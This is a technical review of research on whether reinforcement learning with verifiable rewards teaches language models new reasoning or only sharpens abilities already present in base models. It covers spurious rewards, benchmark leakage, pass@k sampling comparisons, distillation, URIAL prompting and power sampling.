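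Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to a behavior they call code reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It got 60.9% of these solutions right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions containing code to as much as 95.6%. Llama and OLMo base models had no similar behavior to strengthen. When the researchers made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python," it scored 64.4% without further training.

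More frequent use of code can't fully explain the improvement. If the model had used code 95.6% of the time with its old success rates, it would have scored about 59%, not the 71% it reached. Incorrect rewards also worked equally well on MATH500 when the researchers withheld them from any response containing Python. Shao and colleagues mention less repetition as another useful change, which fits what Wang and colleagues found with the smaller model.

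### How a random reward changes a model

For each response in a group, GRPO computes an advantage, A = (r − m)/s, where r is the response's reward and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO makes the response's tokens more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. When the rewards are random, a correct response is penalized as often as it is rewarded, and the average effect on each token's probability is zero. This is true even if most of the responses are correct, because most of the penalized responses are then correct too.

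Shao and colleagues argue that clipping, a safeguard against large changes, upsets this balance. GRPO uses each batch of responses for several updates. At each update, it divides each token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the response. With the usual setting, GRPO applies only penalties to a token once this ratio exceeds 1.2, and only rewards once it falls below 0.8. On average, the updates therefore push a token that has left this range back towards it.

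Clipping treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which is above any possible probability, so clipping never limits its increase. It does push the token up if its probability falls below 0.68. For a token with a probability of 0.02, clipping limits the increase as soon as the probability rises above 0.024. The model also trains only on what it samples, and it mostly samples what is already likely. Over many updates, its most common behaviors become more common whether or not they are good, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B happened to have a good one.

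When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the average token probability stayed roughly constant and random rewards gave no reliable gain, though some runs improved by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that clipping explains the gains. They derive a bound on its effect and conclude that it provides no meaningful learning signal. In their account, clipping makes the model's output less varied, and less variety doesn't by itself improve the output. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and cite work by Oertell and colleagues that found no consistent gain. The results evidently vary with the training setup. Random rewards can strengthen existing habits, but how they do so is less settled.

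### Leaked problems and low starting scores

A model may also get better at recalling answers it has seen. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. The model reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released in May 2025, the Qwen model completed none of the problems.

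Wu, Zhang and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have leaked into the model's training data. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They concluded that leaked problems, not mathematical ability, explain the success of spurious rewards. The evidence of leakage is very strong, but the experiment does not fully support the conclusion. Long calculations with many decimal places are a different task from competition problems, and the model may have had no useful behavior on them for random rewards to strengthen.

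Low starting scores also exaggerated the gains. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that the Qwen base models did much worse with the official chat template, the standard wrapping around a user's question. Much of the apparent learning only returned Qwen2.5-Math-7B to its score without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat ordinary prompting, which requires no training. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the *Spurious Rewards* team, an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as random rewards had.

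In February 2026 Shao and colleagues revised their abstract, which now attributes the effect to clipping and says that the gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". This reading is reasonable, and it limits what the experiment can show about reinforcement learning with correct rewards.

### Tasks the model could already do

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether these effects depend on how good the model already is at the task, which they call model-task alignment. They measured this before training with pass@k, the share of problems the model solves in at least one of k attempts. Measuring it this way avoids the circularity in LIMO's condition about prior knowledge.

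They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and on logic puzzles. By their measure, Qwen was strong in mathematics and Llama was weak. Both were weak on SynLogic, a set of synthetic puzzles, and strong on Operation, in which a model calculates with newly defined symbols.

| Model and test | Before | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Incorrect rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8% | 71.0% | 57.5% | 57.0% |
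| Qwen, Operation | 27.2% | 82.4% | 53.6% | 60.8% |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5% | 42.6% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.8% | 26.4% |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4% | 76.0% | 69.2% | 70.0% |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

On Operation, the most informative test, neither model could complete the problems from partial text, so there was no sign of a leak. Random and incorrect rewards still improved both models, so the effect requires neither leakage nor a Qwen model. Random rewards also added almost nine points to Qwen's score on SynLogic, which doesn't fit the pattern. Wu, Wang and colleagues found a similar limit for training on one example, which generally helped with tasks of the same kind but did little for unfamiliar ones.

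These results support the elicitation view on tasks where the model was already strong, but not on the SynLogic puzzles. There, correct rewards raised Qwen's score by 41 points, while random rewards raised it by only about a fifth as much. Early in this training, the model often got every answer in a batch wrong. Correct rewards did something that random rewards could not, either teaching the model to solve the puzzles or making its rare successes common.

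## Repeated sampling of models before and after reinforcement learning

Repeated sampling can help show whether reinforcement learning taught Qwen to solve the SynLogic puzzles or only made it more reliable. If the base model solves a puzzle a few times in several hundred attempts, reinforcement learning did not have to teach it the solution. Most tests in 2023 used one answer per question, so they couldn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

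### Calculating pass@k

The usual measure is pass@k. Drawing exactly k answers per problem gives a noisy estimate, so researchers draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random k of them would include a correct answer:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of groups that contain only wrong answers. Suppose a model answers a problem ten times and is right twice. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten answers, and 56 of them leave out both correct ones. So pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%, while pass@1 is 20%. A benchmark's score is the average pass@k over its problems.

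Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90% on one and cuts it to zero on the other. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%. But with 50 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only one.

A model's failures are harder to interpret than its successes. Language models give every possible token some probability, so even a bad model would eventually write a correct solution if it had unlimited attempts. A problem described as "never solved" is therefore one the model did not solve in the attempts it was given. A model that fails all 256 attempts at a problem could quite possibly still have a 1% success rate on it.

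### The first results

An early version of the finding appears in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO. DeepSeek's researchers sampled a 7-billion-parameter SFT model on GSM8K and MATH before and after reinforcement learning. The training improved accuracy under majority voting, which takes the most common of K answers, but did not improve pass@K. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had made correct answers more common without improving the model's fundamental capabilities.

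They also suggested why the result might not generalize. They had trained only on questions from the SFT stage and had used an ordinary sampling method, so the model had little opportunity to find anything new. Because both versions had been through SFT, the comparison can't show how much of the ability came from pretraining.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested RLVR broadly in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) with versions that other researchers had trained using GRPO. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem on six benchmarks, giving the base and trained models the same prompt with no worked examples.

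The models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single try, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model led by about nine points with 128 attempts per problem. The pattern was the same for programming problems and for mathematics problems with images, although those comparisons started from instruction-tuned models.

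The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models missed. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a published list covering about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, and missed four that the starting model had solved.

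*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved 23.5% of them on a single random try, 91% within 16 tries and all 29 within 64. The problems are easy, but these results suggest that reinforcement learning did not teach the model any of the solutions from scratch.

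Yue and colleagues claim that RLVR does not extend the range of problems a model can solve, and that it often narrows it. The evidence is better for one claim than for the other. In a controlled experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a harder competition set, and tested it on 821 other problems from the set and on MATH500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
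|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, with almost no loss of coverage. Over the next 300 steps, the model gained three points of accuracy on the Omni-MATH test and lost more than four points of coverage. Its accuracy on the training problems rose much faster, from 26.1% to 42.5%, so some of the lost coverage may be due to overfitting to a small training set. When the researchers compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, all six left pass@256 on MATH500 slightly above the base model's, so reinforcement learning evidently does not always reduce coverage, though it often does.

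### Lucky answers and improbable steps

Some of the base models' successes could be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of finding the right one in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems, those that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K there were 25 such problems for the base model, and it solved 24 of them by valid reasoning at least once. On AIME 2024 there were seven. The researchers set one aside as ambiguous and found valid reasoning for five of the other six. The trained model's figures were similar, at 23 of 25 and four of six.

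The paper prints two base-model solutions as correct, but one contains errors that would keep a strict examiner from giving it full marks. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model adds up the owners of each item and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. Its method is sound and the two errors cancel, so it arrives at the right answer, 73.

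The programming results are better evidence that luck doesn't explain the base models' success. Guessing would almost never produce a program that passes a whole set of tests, yet the base models' coverage still caught up with that of the models trained with reinforcement learning.

Yue and colleagues tested whether the trained model's reasoning was new. They sampled 16 responses from each model to each of two AIME problems and measured the responses' perplexity under the base model, which is low when the base model gives each successive token a high probability. The trained model's responses had perplexities near the low end of the range for the base model's own responses, so they were the kind of text the base model tends to write.

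The perplexity result is weaker evidence than the sampling, partly because it covers only two problems and partly because perplexity averages over all the tokens in a response. If a 1,000-token solution contains a single step to which the base model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000, that step raises the perplexity by less than 1%. A solution can therefore have low perplexity even if it depends on a step that the base model would almost never generate.

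Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current RLVR methods. They noted that reinforcement learning has improved Go programs with no apparent limit, but a language model has far more possible outputs and depends on pretraining to produce sensible ones. Attempts that depart from what it learned in pretraining mostly fail, so training discourages them. They suggested better exploration and tasks with repeated feedback from an environment. They left open whether much longer training would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do. Sampling 32 responses per training problem instead of eight improved coverage slightly, but not enough to overtake the base model.

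### How training narrows coverage

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) offers an explanation of why models can no longer solve some problems after RLVR. Learning to solve some training problems can make a model worse at others, and RLVR mostly reinforces solutions to problems that the base model already solves often. Problems that the base model rarely solves get little reinforcement, and the model may stop being able to solve them.

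Reduced variety explains part of the loss of coverage. Yue and colleagues made a trained model sample less probable tokens more often, until its output was as varied as the base model's. The trained model's coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

Results might differ for agents, which have to call tools and respond to what happens over many turns, because pretraining text contains few examples of this. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 pairs of open models, each consisting of a base model and its developer's post-trained version, on three sets of agent tasks. Giving the base models a simple prompt and a more lenient parser for their tool calls raised the average pass@32 of eight of them on one benchmark from 15% to 49%, so much of their initial shortfall on that benchmark was due to formatting.

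With enough attempts, the base models overtook the post-trained ones in most settings. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the base version of Google's Gemma 4 31B completed over 85% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 56% for the post-trained version. Post-training raised the share of tasks the model always completed from zero to 26%, but also raised the share it never completed from 12% to 44%.

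Larger Gemma base models caught up in fewer attempts. In WebShop, the 31B base model needed about three attempts, while the 4B base model hadn't caught up after 128. Oh and colleagues turned off the post-trained models' extended reasoning for these comparisons, which removed one of the abilities post-training is supposed to provide. The models' developers had also used several kinds of post-training, so reinforcement learning may not have caused all of the losses.

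### Tasks the base model did not solve

The best-known counterexample is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual on a mixture of tasks, including logic puzzles from the Reasoning Gym collection, and took measures to keep its answers varied. They reported tasks that the starting model never solved, however often they sampled it, and that the trained model solved every time.

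In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on ProRL, retested the models with up to 16,384 attempts per puzzle. They found that the starting model often wrote answers in a form that the checking program couldn't read, such as a fraction in the wrong notation. The ProRL model had learned the expected form by training on these puzzles. Some of the original scores of zero may therefore have been due to formatting. Wu, Xuan and colleagues clarified the instructions and made the checker more lenient before comparing the models, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones.

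After these changes, the starting model caught up on many of the puzzles. On a hard graph-coloring task, ProRL scored 96% with one attempt and the starting model scored 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model was ahead, at 40% to ProRL's 30%. On three other tasks, including one about coloring graphs with 20 vertices, ProRL still led at the largest number of attempts tested.

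Wu, Xuan and colleagues also compared the starting model with a later version of ProRL on 3,404 questions from standard benchmarks. The trained model solved 48 questions that the starting model missed, but it missed 175 that the starting model solved. These counts exclude Reasoning Gym, where ProRL had its clearest successes. They also include some noise. If a model solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, two separate runs of that many attempts will disagree almost half the time about whether it can solve the question. Noise alone wouldn't produce so many more losses than gains, but it could account for a good part of the 48.

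Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built the *MATH-Beyond* benchmark from high-school competition problems that small open models had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. Two versions of ProRL solved 8% and 10% of the problems that had defeated their starting model. Another 1.5B model trained by reinforcement learning solved 5%, and a 7B model solved 21%. The researchers note that the 7B model's training had encouraged more exploration.

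The low figures support Yue and colleagues, but they may still be too high. Mayilvahanan and colleagues selected problems that a model had failed in one run, and the same model might solve a few of them in a second run without any training. A fair baseline would be 1,024 new attempts by the starting model.

*RL Grokking Recipe* provides a stronger counterexample. It adapts Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the colored tape they carry, into puzzles that a model solves by writing a program in a newly invented language. The starting model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, wrote no fully correct program in 12,800 attempts (128 at each of 100 test puzzles), so its average success rate was probably below 0.03%.

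The model learned nothing from ordinary reinforcement learning because none of its attempts earned a reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, and after about 100 steps the model produced a few complete solutions. They switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about another 450 steps, fewer than 1% of the programs were correct, and then the success rate rose abruptly. The final model solved all the test puzzles, which were not in its training set.

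No teacher wrote a solution for it, so this is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a procedure that sampling would not have found. However, the starting model had been instruction-tuned, and it must have had some relevant skills because its programs earned partial credit. The method also failed completely on a harder family of puzzles. In another experiment, the researchers replaced partial credit with practice on easier puzzles. The model succeeded when the practice included matching patterns, but not when it included comparing numbers, which was about equally difficult. The model seems to have built the new procedure out of related skills.

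### Adding a few teacher solutions

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, supplemented reinforcement learning with a few solutions written by a teacher model. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail, so they first sampled the model up to 256 times on each training problem to find those it rarely or never solved. The teacher wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those solutions before running GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated the cycle three times.

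Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, the curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. For Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, pass@256 was 40.0% before training, 26.7% after ordinary RLVR and 52.2% after the curriculum.

The method adds the teacher's solutions exactly where the model fails, so the improvement is not evidence that reinforcement learning alone can extend a model's range. Cai and colleagues report results only for the starting model, ordinary RLVR and the full method. Without results for a model trained only on the teacher's solutions, it's unclear what reinforcement learning contributed.

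Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. An 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved only 16.7% of AIME 2024 in 256 attempts, while an older 1.5B distilled model solved 83.3% with the same number of attempts in tests by Wu, Xuan and colleagues. Something in the setup, perhaps a short limit on responses, may have kept the models from finishing. If a response limit was the cause, part of the gain could come from learning to answer within it. Ordinary RLVR also raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, more than the curriculum did. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary RLVR never adds coverage.

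### Solution paths and the status of distillation

Once models were training on their own output instead of demonstrations, researchers asked less about the form of the answers and more about whether models could already generate the correct solution paths. The newer question is easier to test because researchers can look for a solution path by sampling, whereas they had never agreed on what counted as a format. But pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, gives the same result for one success in 1,000 attempts as for 1,000 successes. It therefore doesn't measure reliability, which is most of what users gain from reinforcement learning.

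At each step of training, a model that learns from its own attempts can reinforce only the solutions it writes. Over many steps, it can still learn solutions that it had almost no chance of writing at the start, because improving on easier problems changes what it writes on harder ones. The Manufactoria model, for example, eventually wrote programs that its starting version had practically no chance of producing.

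Demonstrations have no such limit, so Yue and colleagues treat distillation as different in kind from reinforcement learning. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning. The distilled model did much better at every number of attempts, and they concluded that it had learned new reasoning patterns from its teacher. MATH-Beyond reports a similar result. Two Qwen3 models distilled from stronger ones solved 59% and 66% of the problems that their base models had failed 1,024 times, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues caution that the distilled models' training differed too much from that of the reinforcement learning models for a direct comparison.

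The LIMO and s1 teams, by contrast, had described the same kind of training as elicitation. The disagreement is partly about quantity, since DeepSeek used hundreds of times as many examples, and partly about what counts as evidence. The LIMO and s1 teams cited the small number of training examples as evidence of elicitation, whereas Yue and colleagues tested whether the base model could reach the same solutions by repeated sampling.

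These standards can lead to opposite conclusions about the same experiment. Cai and colleagues used at most 43 teacher solutions per round, so by LIMO's reasoning the training must have elicited a latent ability. But the trained models solved problems that the starting models had missed in 256 attempts, which counts as new reasoning under Yue and colleagues' pass@k standard. The pass@k standard is better because it tests the starting model directly.

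If distillation teaches new reasoning, the evidence on reinforcement learning is harder to interpret. ProRL and the other reinforcement learning models tested on MATH-Beyond all started from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. When one of those starting models solves a problem, this shows that the ability existed before reinforcement learning, but the ability could have come from distillation rather than pretraining.

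The same difficulty applies to the AI systems that proved several long-open theorems in autumn 2026. Their proofs show that a finished system can produce correct mathematics it could not have copied from its training data, but not which training stage supplied the ability, because the systems had gone through every stage and also used a great deal of computation. A direct test would give the base model the same tools and budget and use a proof checker to grade its attempts. Success would be strong evidence for elicitation, because a long formal proof can't realistically be found by guessing. Failure would be less informative, because the base model might be able to do each step but not reliably enough to finish. If a proof takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will complete the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. Training that raised its reliability to 99%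 per step would let it succeed more than a third of the time, which would look like a new ability even if the base model could already do every step.

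## Prompts, decoding and token replacement on the base model

Repeated sampling shows what a base model can do given hundreds of attempts and someone to pick out the right answer. Other researchers have tried to get a tuned model's behaviour from the base model in a single answer, without changing its weights. They put examples in the prompt, change the decoding method, or let the tuned model choose a few tokens. If a small intervention is enough, training may have added little. But the size of an intervention can be misleading, especially when the tuned model helps to choose it.

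### Ranking a tuned model's tokens

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared chat models with their base models token by token. The chat model first answered a prompt, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the prompt and the chat model's answer up to that point, then checked how highly the base model ranked the chat model's next token. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

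Across 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of the tokens ranked first and 92.2% were in the top three. In a breakdown of three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, one tuned with RLHF and two with SFT alone, 5% to 7% of positions were shifted, slightly less than the 7.8% these averages imply. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and the beginnings of apologies and refusals. Factual words were mostly unshifted. In one answer about dogs, the base model's first choices included the correct breed, "Chihuahua", and details of its weight and length. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches the style of an assistant and that the knowledge comes from the base model.

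The comparison is good evidence about facts, but the base model predicted "Chihuahua" after it was given the opening of the chat model's answer. Disagreement also fell as the answer went on, which Lin and colleagues took as further support for the hypothesis, but a language model usually predicts any text better when it is given more of it. Even at 77.7% agreement, the base model would have chosen a different token about once every four or five positions, so on its own it would soon have been writing a different answer. The rankings therefore show that the base model assigns high probability to the chat model's answer, not that it would produce one like it.

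### Three examples in a prompt

To get such answers from base models, Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt called URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment). It contains general instructions for an assistant and three fixed examples. At 1,011 tokens, it is a very short program in the sense that Vergara-Browne and colleagues later used. The example answers start by engaging with the question, list numbered points where that suits the topic, and end with a summary. In one example, a user asks for ways to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests something better.

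GPT-4 graded answers to 800 ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. ChatGPT graded answers to another 200 prompts for safety. The table gives the averages over all six qualities.

| Base model | Plain prompt | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

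GPT-4 scored 4.80. The style of the examples mattered a great deal, since those with plain answers raised Llama-2-7B only to 3.18. But the URIAL prompt also raised the model's factuality score from 3.14 to 4.16, so the improvement was not only in style. Lin and colleagues found that the prompted models were still weak at coding and mathematics, and wrote that such tasks may need tuning.

URIAL's lead over tuned models did not last. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on more base models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* They used MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn questions with answers graded from 1 to 10.

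| Base model | URIAL, first turn | Tuned, first turn | URIAL, second turn | Tuned, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL scored higher than the tuned version on the first turn only with Mistral-7B v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, which Lin and colleagues had already tested. From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, the first-turn score rose by 0.1 with URIAL and by almost 1.6 with the tuned version. The original result may therefore be partly due to the post-training of 2023, which was easier to match.

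Some of the second-turn weakness came from the prompt, whose examples have only one turn. Adding a second turn to them raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. The official tuned version scored 7.73. Zhao and colleagues also tried 100 extra examples and kept those that raised the score most. Adding three examples chosen this way raised the same model's first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.81, about two thirds of the way to the tuned version's score. However, they chose the examples using the same benchmark, and the gains on AlpacaEval 2.0 were less consistent.

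Part of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings rather than its prompt text. Lowering the temperature makes probable tokens more probable, and at zero the program always picks the most probable token. Lin and colleagues had used zero, together with a penalty on repetition. With the same settings and no examples, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn, against 7.00 with URIAL. The tuned version did well at almost any setting. On this evidence, tuning partly makes good behaviour less dependent on decoding settings, which is useful but does not require new knowledge.

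Prompting and fine-tuning with the same few examples gave similar first-turn scores. The benefit of prompting levelled off after 10 to 30 examples, while fine-tuning kept improving the models up to the full set of 4,000. Fine-tuning on single-turn examples also improved second-turn scores, whereas adding them to the prompt lowered those scores below the base model's. A prompt that works is good evidence that the base model already had the ability, though a failed prompt is only weak evidence against this.

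### Answers without questions

Zhao and colleagues also tested the questions and answers in the example prompt separately. With Mistral-7B v0.2, the three answers alone scored almost as high as the complete examples (6.94 against 6.99), while the questions alone scored lower than no examples (5.90 against 6.52). The model evidently needed examples of what an answer looks like, but not of how answers relate to questions.

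Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, found the same thing with fine-tuning. They trained Llama-2-7B on LIMA's responses with the instructions removed. On AlpacaEval 2, this model won 43.3% of comparisons against one trained on LIMA's complete examples, where 50% would be a tie. The untuned model won 2.4%. Results were similar with OLMo-7B, whose developers did not intentionally include instruction-tuning data in its pretraining. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes a similar experiment that also left out the marker for the user's turn, and reports that the models still processed instructions effectively.

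In 80.4% of cases, the base Llama-2-7B model gave the right response to an instruction a higher probability than a response to a different instruction. The instruction-tuned version did so in 77.4% of cases. The base model could match answers to questions, but it gave more probability to continuations that weren't answers.

Training on a single kind of task also worked. A model trained only on 571 poems won 22.9% of comparisons, and one trained on 1,000 grade-school mathematics solutions won 23.7%, although the test prompts covered many kinds of requests. The exception was the model trained on chess, which answered nearly every prompt with a chess game and won 2.1%.

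These experiments change the model's weights, so they are only indirect evidence of what it can do without training. Hewitt and colleagues therefore also tested the base model with its weights unchanged, using three rules that adjust its probabilities as it generates text. The rules make the end of the answer gradually more likely, penalize tokens that have already appeared, and make 15 tokens more or less likely by fixed amounts, for example making "I" and "should" less likely. With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons. Removing any one of them reduced this to between 10.4% and 16.3%.

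The experiment addresses Hewitt and colleagues' objection to the token rankings, which is that a change affecting few tokens isn't necessarily simple. A weak chess program may choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but working out which 5% of moves to change, and how, could be very complicated. For chat, the rules show that a fairly simple change helps, though 24.4% is still well short of 50%.

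### Power sampling

The same approach can be tried on reasoning. If reinforcement learning only makes a base model's likely answers more likely, a program should be able to do that without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raised the base model's probability p(x) for each complete answer x to a power α and rescaled the results to sum to one:

p_α(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α

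They mostly used α = 4, which turns an answer twice as probable as another into one 16 times as probable.

Lowering the temperature applies the same operation to each token separately, which can give a different result. Suppose a model can start with word A, which leads to one answer with a probability of 40%, or word B, which leads to three answers with a probability of 20% each. With α = 2, lowering the temperature gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 0.6² = 0.36, so the program usually picks B and ends up with one of the less probable answers. Power sampling squares the probabilities of the complete answers first, so A's weight is 0.16, B's is 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, and the program favours A. Karan and Du argue that this suits reasoning, where a probable step can lead to many poor continuations.

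No program can add up the probabilities of every possible answer, so they approximate power sampling by repeated revision. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature. The program picks a random position in the answer so far, has the model rewrite everything from there, and compares the new version x′ with the old version x. It accepts the new one with probability

A = min(1, [p(x′)^α q(x|x′)] / [p(x)^α q(x′|x)])

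where q(x′|x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the current version is x. The q terms correct for the fact that the model proposes some rewrites more often than others. After ten such steps, the model adds another block and the process repeats, for up to 16 blocks. The program never checks whether an answer is correct.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
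|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Power sampling came within four points of GRPO on MATH500 for both Qwen models and beat it on HumanEval's programming problems. It also kept the base model's variety. With many attempts per problem, it solved as many MATH500 problems as the base model, while GRPO solved fewer.

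The programming comparison favors the method because the GRPO models had trained only on mathematics, which made Phi worse at programming. Most of the improvement also comes from low temperature, which requires no extra computation. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, low temperature accounted for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained, and the other 5.8 required generating nearly nine times as many tokens. Because the model could recite many MATH500 problems, some of its most probable answers may have been memorized.

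*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes a version of the method up to ten times faster than the original, but later work hasn't settled why the method helps. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that the existing programs don't sample from the power distribution with a realistic amount of compute. In one test of a version that develops 64 answers in parallel, the final answers came from only six distinct beginnings. A simpler program that periodically keeps the most probable partial answers and copies them achieved most of the same gains. Talwar and colleagues then fine-tuned models to match the power distribution much more closely. The improvement over low-temperature sampling was inconsistent and appeared only when the base model was already reasonably good at the task.

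That limit makes sense, because favouring probable answers helps only if correct answers tend to be more probable than wrong ones. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the best value of α differs from question to question, depending on how much more probable the correct answers are. Power sampling would probably help little on hard problems, where a base model is usually wrong.

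### Borrowing the RL model's tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without prior SFT, and compared several ways of making the base model match the resulting RL model. They allowed most methods 16 attempts per problem, but compared power sampling with ordinary sampling using eight attempts each. They limited each answer to 8,192 tokens. The base model's average accuracy was 10.00% and the RL model's was 19.32%.

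Power sampling gave no consistent gain. On the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, it scored 10.00%, the same as ordinary sampling. On the 30 from 2025, it scored 13.75%, but always choosing the most probable token scored 13.33%. Power sampling also raised the share of cases in which the base model gave no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. On the larger Qwen3-8B, it did slightly worse than ordinary sampling.

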